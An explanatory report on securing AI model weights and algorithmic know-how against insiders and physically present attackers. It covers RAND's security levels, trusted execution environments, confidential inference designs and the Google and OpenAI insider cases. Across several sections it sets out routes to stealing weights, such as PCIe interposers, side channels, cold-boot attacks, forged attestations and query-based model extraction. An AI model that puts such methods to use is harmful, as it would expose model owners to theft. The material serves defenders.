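# Protecting AI models from insiders and attackers with physical access

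## What must stay secret, and who can get near it

The owner of a trained AI model may want to keep two parts of it secret. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training. The architecture is the structure those numbers fit into, which consists of the model's layers, their types and sizes, and the connections between them. Anyone who has both can run the model, and model confidentiality means keeping both from people the owner has not authorised to have them. Thieves can steal a model over a network, but insiders and physical-proximity attackers have closer access. An insider has a job that gives authorised access to systems, buildings or hardware. A physical-proximity attacker can touch the hardware or measure it from nearby, with or without a login. The hardware may be a rack of accelerators in a data centre (chips such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI models) or an edge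 device, which runs a model where people use it, such as a camera, a car, a phone or an office server.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the main reference work. RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for it. The report concentrates on weights because they hold most of what a developer has paid for. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, but still needs the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

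A copy of the weights contains the same numbers as the original, so it works equally well. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can run the copy without the owner's usage limits or monitoring, and once the file has spread, nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

RAND judges the architecture harder to guard than the weights because it is so small. An engineer can memorize it, and many more people need to know it to do their work. A thief may also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

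The weights are bigger, but even a model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up only about 1 terabyte and fits on one portable drive. At 1 gigabyte per second, a speed that fast portable drives reach, copying it takes about 17 minutes. RAND advises defenders to assume an even smaller target, because models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, which halves the file, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities. Size does help the defender if the server's output is limited. One of RAND's example safeguards caps it at 400 kilobytes an hour, and at that rate copying the same terabyte would take about 285 years. The cap gives small models little protection. A vision model with five million one-byte weights, a plausible size for one used in a camera, could be copied out in half a day.

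### The path of the weights through a machine

A model's weights are more exposed once it goes into service. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights keep changing during training, which takes place in a few tightly managed clusters. A deployed model stays unchanged for long periods on many machines, often in data centres owned by another company.

The weights typically start out encrypted on each machine's disk. When the service starts, the server decrypts them into host memory, the working memory of its main processor, and sends them over the PCIe link to the accelerator's own memory. They stay there while the service runs, and the compute cores read them again for every piece of output. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators spread them over several. These accelerators exchange data over fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink inside a rack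 and over a network between racks.

An ordinary server encrypts data on disk but not in memory. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of a commercial AI service, the company that supplies the machine can therefore read anything in host memory. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private model serving, also starts from the problem that a cloud host can examine the memory of the virtual machines it rents out.

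The main technical defence is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts what the area writes to main memory and blocks other software from reading it. Confidential computing means running work inside TEEs so that data stays protected while in use. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators extend the protected area to the GPU. According to Jain and colleagues, most inference (running a finished model to get answers) still runs without this protection because it adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to response times. The table compares the two kinds of server, based largely on Jain and colleagues' description.

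| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Host memory | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link from host to accelerator | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between accelerators | Unencrypted | Encrypted within the protected group |
| Accelerator memory | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, behind access controls |
| Compute cores | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, behind access controls |

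Accelerator memory stays unencrypted even in the better case. Jain and colleagues explain that decrypting the weights on every read would be too slow for the cores, so the hardware restricts who can read the memory instead. They infer from this design that an attacker who probes the hardware could still recover the weights, though the attack would be hard to carry out because the memory sits in the same package as the processor. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a software attack in which one program copied another's language-model weights out of such memory on a shared GPU.

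A thief who captures raw memory or link traffic lacks the software's record of which bytes belong to which layer. Jain and colleagues argue that this hardly matters. Common serving software puts the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out the layer boundaries and sizes from the data itself. (Their own proposal is to scramble that layout, and they present it as a way to raise the thief's costs, with no promise of secrecy.)

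A TEE is of little use to a model's owner unless the owner can verify that a distant machine really has one, which attestation makes possible. The hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the software it runs, and the owner's key server checks the statement before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* outlines a scheme in which the weights travel encrypted and remain useless until they reach a TEE that has passed this check. Anthropic gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt such tools, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers design principles and security risks. Attestation depends on a signing key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can sign false statements.

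### Five positions an attacker can hold

An employee with a login needs no special equipment and little skill to steal a model's weights. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, give the user full access to the weights. The employee can then steal them by copying a file, and has plenty of time to do it because they come back every day. The risk depends on how many people have such access, whether the system lets anyone read the weights directly, and how closely someone watches the logs. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure until the number is in the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unfeasible. Colleagues' vigilance helps only some of the time. In a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had noticed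 worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking data. The employee may also be working for someone else without knowing who it is, because a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's convictions.

People in the building without access rights, such as cleaners, visitors and electricians, have no login or keys, but they can reach unattended computers, open ports and discarded drives. RAND recounts how attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record typing, on computers at the Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. The equipment can be cheap. A cable with a hidden remote-control chip cost $180 when RAND wrote. But the intruder usually still has to wait for an employee to log in, and then acts with that employee's permissions. The main obstacles are locked doors, guards,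 searches for unfamiliar devices and the risk of arrest, though a well-funded attacker can shift that risk onto others by hiring local criminals.

A technician who spends a few minutes at a rack has a legitimate reason to be inside the locked doors. If a cloud company owns the data centre, the model's owner may have no way to vet this person. A stolen disk yields only encrypted data if the keys are stored elsewhere, so the links between components are a better target. The technician could tap them with an interposer, a device that sits between two components to observe or alter the signals between them. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed neural networks without loss from traffic on the PCIe link alone. The weights cross that link when the service starts, which may not happen again for weeks, so the technician has to leave a device in place, hope that no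 inspection finds it, and recover what it recorded. This also takes considerably more skill than copying a file.

Someone nearby who measures but does not touch relies on a side channel, which is information that leaks through physical effects of computing, such as power use or electromagnetic emission. One recording of a side channel during one run of the model is a trace. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks on neural networks, describe leakage through timing, power and electromagnetic fields. An attacker can sometimes read the sequence of operations from a single trace. Individual weights take statistics. A unit in a simple network computes

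c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the x values are inputs, the w values are weights and b is a further learned number, the bias. In correlation analysis the attacker uses known inputs, guesses a secret value, predicts the leakage that the resulting intermediate values would cause, and keeps the guess that best matches the traces. Every method of reading weights in the survey needs the architecture first, either extracted or assumed, which gives the architecture more importance here than it has for an employee who copies files.

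An attacker in the next room probably can't steal a whole large model through a side channel. RAND reports that many experts consider this infeasible because the weights are so large and side channels carry so little information per second. A decryption key is tiny by comparison and unlocks the whole file. RAND cites researchers who extracted keys from outside a room with equipment worth $3,000. Such an attacker runs little risk of detection and is limited mainly by distance, electrical noise and the skill needed to interpret the recorded signals. Horváth and colleagues also list assumptions common to the attacks they reviewed, including that the target has no countermeasures and that the attacker has an identical device to practise on.

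Someone who owns a device has unlimited time with it and can meet the last of those assumptions by buying a second one. Nobody is watching, and a ruined chip costs the price of a replacement. The owner can choose the inputs, record traces for months, open the casing, or disturb the chip's clock and voltage until it makes errors. The remaining obstacles are equipment, skill and whatever protection the maker built in. An attacker doesn't have to be the legal owner. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who fixes an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model. They also count cloud companies as plausible attackers, because these companies hold their customers' models on their own hardware.

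### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Seven involve unauthorised physical access, from walking into a server room to armed break-in and military takeover. RAND's example of a military takeover is Myanmar's 2021 coup, when soldiers broke into data centres. Five involve human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and placing a trained candidate in a job. The category "nontrivial access to data or networks" covers side channels, eavesdropping and getting into machines with no internet connection, often with a USB stick that somebody carries in. Supply-chain attacks can also depend on people, such as a vendor's staff. The other five categories mostly concern software and passwords.

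The experts also estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. These figures are rounded expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about physical access, side channels, supply chains and human recruitment, so the estimates are least trustworthy when the attacker is a person on the site.

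Two of the 38 vectors involve theft through a model's public query interface, which is a separate problem. A customer sends the model many questions and uses the answers to build a substitute that behaves like it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this a model extraction attack. The customer needs no physical access to the hardware and usually ends up with an imitation, although RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models' actual weights this way. Locks and TEEs don't protect against this kind of theft, and the defences consist largely of monitoring queries and altering or limiting the answers.

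For each class of attacker RAND defined a security level, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures against insiders and people on site |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Guarded cloud data centres; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Only authorised people in the data centre; weights on servers, never on laptops |
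| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in; no direct reading of the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | No entry for one or two people without further approval; no phones near the machines; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; a fully isolated network for weights not in production use |

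RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each meant to hold if all the others fail.

The important step for protecting against insiders is from SL2 to SL3. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by Nevo, who was first author on RAND's report, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In 2026 RAND published more detailed controls for SL3.

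Defending against state-backed attackers with physical access requires SL4 and SL5. RAND wants the TEEs at SL4 to withstand physical attack, and noted in 2024 that those in GPUs did not. SL5 requires supervised access, which resembles two-person integrity, a rule that nobody is alone with a protected system. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A separate SL5 Standard addresses this problem.

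## Insiders at Google and OpenAI, and controls against them

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the company's AI data centres. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He stole thousands of pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

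Ding took trade secrets about AI infrastructure, not model weights. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the documents described Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own accelerators), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Someone with these documents could build a better machine for training models, but would still have to train a model.

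According to the indictment, Ding uploaded the files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. It alleges that he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, which averages only about three a day over that period.

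Ding's copying looked like ordinary work. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, an analysis for the law firm BakerHostetler, McConnell (2026) points out that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools, and that such copying can go on for months without setting off alarms meant for outsiders. Pasting text into a new document also removes any label that a monitoring tool might search for. Traffic from Google's offices to Google's own cloud service is probably some of the most ordinary traffic on the company's network.

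Around June 2022, while still working at Google, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young company in China. By December he was joining investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and that November he circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it seem that he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Google eventually noticed unusual activity and reported it to the authorities.

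On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that Ding intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, as the crime requires. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, although the standard range was zero to six months. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

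### A recorder in an OpenAI conference room

The OpenAI case is still an allegation. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked there as an engineer since July 2025, has pleaded not guilty.

The criminal complaint alleges that OpenAI staff found an audio recorder around 30 September 2026 in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television, probably on 28 September. According to the Justice Department's summary of the complaint, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan had no authority to use the room or attend those meetings.

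The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him nearby during September, either eight times or nearly a dozen (press accounts of the complaint differ). OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October it recorded him entering and looking behind the television. Around the same time he left a bag in another room, and staff who opened it found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

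Investigators also found earlier signs in his questions to an internal AI tool, which Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the complaint, dates between 17 August and 16 September. He asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and requested a list of that day's meetings in one room. A chatbot account linked to his spouse also contained questions about building and disguising a recorder.

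The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

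In November, prosecutors added that they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times. They accused him of recording dozens of meetings in three weeks of September. A device installed on the 28th cannot account for all of those meetings, so if the prosecutors are right, the recording began earlier or elsewhere. Prosecutors also described contacts between Alfozan and Saudi Arabia's communications minister. His lawyers replied that the government had produced no evidence of work for Saudi intelligence, and portrayed him as an over-curious tinkerer.

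Prosecutors then told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at a hearing on 24 November, one of them said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (quoted from the New York Times in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay. OpenAI gave its assurance in October, before the later findings, but nothing prosecutors have reported since involves weights.

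Several former employees said the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that staff had been warning the company's leaders about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Their main example was the company's "monorepo", a single repository that holds most of its code. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Three of the five said employees often modified internal tools without security tests.

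OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against both insiders and outside attackers. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the monorepo contains no weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The critics are anonymous, and some of what they describe may be out of date. But the security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 its researchers broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the monorepo, so the concern about how much one account can access still applied then.

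### RAND's SL3 controls, tested on the two cases

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is a detailed plan for stopping insiders and organised criminals from stealing weights. It proposes 262 controls, such as reviewing access logs or cancelling a leaver's login, to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains.

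RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them gradually within six to 12 months. That is 22 to 44 controls a month, but a company that already follows NIST's catalogue will have many of them in place. The catalogue and the SL3 benchmark that RAND set in 2024 give a good idea of what such measures involve. The Google and OpenAI cases are a useful test of the controls, although warning signs are easier to see afterwards.

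Tight control of the weights would have made no difference in either. RAND's 2024 benchmark bars staff from reading weights directly, but Ding copied documents and the recorder picked up speech. The broader principle in NIST's catalogue is least privilege: people get only the access that their tasks require. If Google had applied it strictly to documents, Ding might have come away with less, since his haul ranged from chips to network cards to the software that coordinates them. He presumably needed some of this for his job, so he could still have stolen that part. (Confidential computing applies a similar limit to administrators.)

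Rules on removable media restrict the drives that employees may plug into company machines, but Ding uploaded files to a personal cloud account instead. Blocking such uploads would have closed that route and is probably the measure that would have helped Google most. The filter would have had to tell a personal Google Cloud account from a corporate one, which is harder than blocking an unfamiliar website. At OpenAI, the recorder was plugged into the USB port of a television, which few people would think to include in a policy on removable media. Disabling spare ports in sensitive rooms would have made the recorder harder to install, but a recorder can also run on a battery.

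The 2024 benchmark's guidance on physical entry concentrates on the data centre, but offices are usually much easier to move around in. If the complaint is right, Alfozan entered a room he was not authorised to use, and a lock that opened only for authorised people would have kept him out or recorded an attempt. NIST's catalogue also contains a control that covers searches for hidden surveillance devices. According to Antena 3, OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, so a measure of this kind did work. If the device was planted on 28 September, the check found it after two days, but if someone had been recording in that room for three weeks, earlier checks either missed it or never took place.

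Ding's badge illustrates a different problem with entry controls. An ordinary card reader identifies the card but not the person holding it. Google could have exposed the trick by comparing the badge records with camera footage or with Ding's login locations. The uploads had probably ended by then, since he was in China to promote a company he founded in 2023. But the discovery might still have led Google to his cloud account before he downloaded the files in December.

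Monitoring cumulative transfers offered the best chance of catching Ding early. A running total of everything each employee sends to personal accounts would have shown hundreds of files within months, whereas an alarm for unusually large transfers would probably have missed three documents a day. At OpenAI, the questions to the internal AI tool began six weeks before anyone found the recorder. Most of them would have been poor warning signs, because new employees often ask where the meeting rooms are. Asking for a list of the day's meetings in a particular room is more suspicious if the person has no business there. A simple precaution is to give such a tool the same permissions as the employee using it, so that it can't reveal a calendar the employee couldn't open directly.

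Vetting Ding when Google hired him would probably have found nothing. He had worked there for about three years when the uploads began, and his talks with Rongshu date from roughly the same time. Regular declarations of outside work would have forced him to disclose his companies or lie about them, and a lie helps the employer only if someone checks it. Alfozan's Saudi contacts were partly public, since he hosted a round table that the communications minister attended. A duty to report contacts with foreign officials would have alerted the security team to this, but meeting a minister is not evidence of spying. Graded vetting and rules against working alone belong to the stricter levels above SL3.

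NIST's catalogue calls for employers to cancel a departing employee's access, recover company property and hold an exit interview. These steps would have come too late with Ding, who made his last upload about seven months before he left. A search of his past uploads would have been more useful, but finding the first file would have required logs going back 19 months, and many companies delete records sooner than that. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan after the discovery, so the usual departure checks could not have exposed him. Prosecutors say the recordings were on his personal laptop, which an employer normally has no right to search.

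### Insider-threat programmes in ordinary companies

Most of these measures are not specific to AI. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) describes Xiaoqing Zheng, a turbine engineer whom prosecutors accused of sending General Electric's design models and engineering drawings to a business partner in China. A jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven. McConnell describes another employee, Xiaorong You, who used a method similar to Ding's to take formulas for coatings worth about $120 million, moving them to personal accounts and external drives.

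In the programme that McConnell recommends, the legal, compliance, personnel, IT and security departments work together. They review whether each person's access still fits their current project, and keep permanent logs of who opens and transfers files. They also combine technical signs, such as uploads to a cloud account or work at odd hours, with behavioural signs, such as undisclosed business interests or travel that doesn't fit the job. Working together matters because each department may have only some of the relevant information. In Ding's case, the security staff could have known about the uploads while the personnel department knew his travel dates, and neither would have looked alarming alone.

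McConnell warns that the same alarms won't catch every insider. An employee who copies secrets for a foreign state may do so for years, so the employer needs long-term records to see the pattern. An administrator who sells network access to a ransomware gang is more likely to be caught through misuse of privileges or a sudden change in behaviour. Criminal groups now approach unhappy or recently dismissed workers on LinkedIn, and some place their own people inside companies under false identities. A careful identity check at hiring would help against these false identities, though it would not have helped with Ding.

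Companies can't rely much on the courts to deter theft. Zheng received two years in prison and Ding less than one, while the material in each case was potentially worth far more than the fine or restitution. Prosecution also starts after the secrets have been stolen.

### What the controls cost

Security slows research down, and AI companies are racing each other. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to the Indian Express. A shared repository lets an engineer reuse a colleague's work without asking, and every restriction on it slows someone down. Security also takes staff away from other work. One source told Reuters that in August a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Managers understandably put security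 off, because it delays everyone immediately and its benefit is that a theft doesn't happen.

Monitoring also means watching many people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its software flags the thief and 1 per cent of everyone else. About 50 innocent people might then face questions about late hours, a trip abroad or a side business, all of which can have private explanations. Narrow rules produce fewer false alarms. A rule against sending company files to personal accounts also reveals far less about an employee's life than a system that scores travel and working hours. The measures that best fit the Google and OpenAI cases, a filter on uploads and a lock on a meeting room, are both narrow.

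Nationality is a poor shortcut for identifying insider threats. The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, charged dozens of professors and professionals, and later dropped some of the cases. It closed the programme in February 2022 amid criticism that it showed bias, as UPI reports. Ding claimed that prosecutors at his trial had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but the judge rejected the claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In his statement on the OpenAI arrest, Attorney General Todd Blanche referred to an attempted theft "by a Saudi national". Weeks later, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of work for a foreign government.

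Ding and Alfozan were both lawful permanent residents of the United States. A company that barred everyone with a similar background would lose many honest engineers to exclude very few thieves. It would also miss thieves of other nationalities, who may not know which state they are working for. Ding's handling of the files and Alfozan's alleged movements in the building would have been equally suspicious if the men had been US citizens.

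### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Even if a model's weights are perfectly protected, a rival could still steal the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, studies how to protect "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, thanks to better algorithms. At that rate the requirement falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year (2^(12/8)), so a rival who learns a few years' worth of secret improvements can get the same performance with far less hardware.

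Weights are a large file that a company can keep on a small number of servers. Insights are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a transcript of 160 hours of meetings would be about 9 megabytes of text. A terabyte of weights is more than 100,000 times larger. A cap on a server's output that would delay the theft of those weights for centuries would let the transcript through in about a day, and it wouldn't affect a recorder in the meeting room.

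Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against insights. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people and weak personnel practices as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Many leaks happen without theft. For example, an employee may say too much at a conference or over dinner, which an upload filter can't detect. Leaks by departing staff are even harder to prevent, because an employer can take back a laptop but not what the employee remembers. Ding's documents left records on a network. If he had instead memorised the main design choices and described them to his new colleagues, prosecutors would have had much less evidence.

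The RAND researchers' main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. They define five insight security levels to match the five levels for weights. The first two are largely good ordinary practice. The third adds formal classification of information, insider-threat programmes and separate network segments, and a normal company can probably manage it. The fourth and fifth could require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might need government help to achieve some of these. OpenAI's monorepo, as its critics describe it, is nearly the opposite of compartmentalisation.

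Dividing knowledge among staff can slow research, because researchers often make progress by hearing about a problem in someone else's project. AI companies have kept a fairly open culture partly to attract people who want to work that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights at the two highest security levels, because the restrictions reach into everyday conversation. They leave each company to decide which insights justify the restrictions. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2, they write, if it judges that attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The Google and OpenAI cases are a reason to be careful with that judgement, since Ding stole know-how and, on the allegations so far, the recorder was there to capture it. But these are only two cases,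 and a successful theft of weights might never have been discovered.

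## Confidential inference on verified hardware

Rules for employees only help where the model's owner is the employer. A developer that rents servers also has to worry about the cloud company's administrators and technicians, whom it neither hires nor supervises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for this situation, called confidential inference, which should keep a model secret even from the people who operate the server. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.)

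The design has three parties: the model owner, the user who sends prompts, and the service provider that runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible thieves. Encryption alone can't protect the weights, because an accelerator needs them in readable form to run the model. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, would remove that need but is not yet practical for large models. The design therefore keeps the readable weights inside a TEE.

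### From encrypted file to running model

The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that fetches, decrypts and runs a model. It contains no secrets of its own, so the owner can let anyone inspect it. Its only connection to the outside is a tunnel to ordinary software on the same machine. The process has seven steps, each of which requires trusting somebody.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and architecture with a data key and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A key service encrypts the data key in turn, so it never has to handle the huge file itself. The owner must trust its own staff at this point, because a readable copy of the weights exists until somebody destroys it.

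2. The server boots, and a security chip measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip combines the measurements into one running value:

   new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next component)

If anyone changes, removes or reorders a component, the final value will be different. The provider decides what to boot, but the owner trusts the hardware maker to have built a chip that records it correctly.

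3. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs an attestation that contains the measurements and the public key. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software. Everyone has to trust that nobody has extracted such a key, an assumption that the TEE.fail attack on server memory later put in doubt.

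4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. The owner must trust whoever maintains that list. In the reference design in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a separate attestation service does the checking and can pass the evidence to Nvidia or Intel, so the owner may also depend on the chip maker's verification service.

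5. The key service encrypts the data key with the TEE's public key and sends it over. Only the private key inside the TEE can unlock it. An administrator who copies a genuine attestation and submits it as their own therefore gets a reply they can't read. The owner trusts the people who run the key service not to give the data key to anyone else.

6. The loader decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator and runs the model. The owner now depends on the loader's code, the isolation of the TEE and the accelerator's own protection.

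7. The answers leave encrypted. In the stricter version, the user's device checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and the answer comes back the same way. In a simpler version, the provider decrypts the traffic before it reaches the TEE. The provider can then read prompts and answers, though it still can't read the weights.

### Bringing the accelerator inside the boundary

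The TEE has to include the accelerator, which is separate from the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this.

An accelerator with native support has its own TEE. It turns off debugging tools, signs attestations and encrypts everything it sends out. In the strictest arrangement, only the accelerator can obtain the data key, and the main processor forwards a file it can't decrypt. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. *OpenPcc*, an open-source prototype, combines the TEEs of an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU and checks the attestations of both.

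Even with native support, the weights are readable in the accelerator's private memory, where a flaw in the chip, its firmware or its driver could expose them. If the main processor also decrypts the weights, a flaw in either one's TEE could expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the links between accelerators, which need their own encryption.

If an accelerator lacks native TEE support, the owner can build a bridge, in which the hardware or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) gives a TEE on the main processor exclusive use of the accelerator. It is simpler to treat an entire virtual machine as the TEE and attach the accelerator to it, but the TEE then includes an operating system and all its services, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. In both versions, the weights cross the PCIe link unencrypted, which exposes them to an interposer.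 A bridge also needs separate measures to isolate the accelerator's memory and disable its debugging features.

Anthropic was working on a bridged system when it published *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). The system's loader runs on a separate virtual machine and looks to the rest of the system like an accelerator. It accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, a requirement meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. Most of the software that serves the model stays outside the loader, where engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk.

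Techniques for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor, which is a large concession in a design meant to remove the need to trust the provider.

### A cloud administrator and a technician at the rack

Suppose a cloud administrator controls all the software outside the TEE, including the hypervisor. If they copy the stored file, they get only encrypted data. The TEE blocks their access to the loader's memory. They could start a modified loader that writes the weights to disk, but its measurements would not match the approved list, so the key service would withhold the key. The same check denies the key to a loader running in debug mode, unless the owner has approved that mode.

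The administrator also controls the tunnel and can tamper with everything that passes through it. Proper encryption makes this useless, but a loader that fails to check certificates correctly could connect to an impostor. The administrator can always switch the machine off, which the design isn't meant to prevent. They can also keep the encrypted file for years in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

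Those defences need a TEE that is protected from the hypervisor. Anthropic's interim arrangement relied on the provider to secure the hypervisor, so an administrator who controlled the hypervisor could probably read the weights from the loader's memory.

A technician at the rack can instead exploit the system's assumptions about physical security. Attestation doesn't reveal which building a chip is in or who is standing next to it. With a bridged accelerator, the technician can tap the PCIe link. Native support encrypts that link, so the technician would have to attack the server's memory or the inside of the accelerator package. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what is left in its memory, as a risk. Someone could also tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data centre.

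The most valuable target is the key that signs attestations. With it, a thief could falsely attest that an ordinary computer is an approved TEE, and the key service would send that computer the data key. The thief would also need the encrypted weights, which the administrator can copy. The thief and the administrator could therefore steal the model together, though each could do little harm alone.

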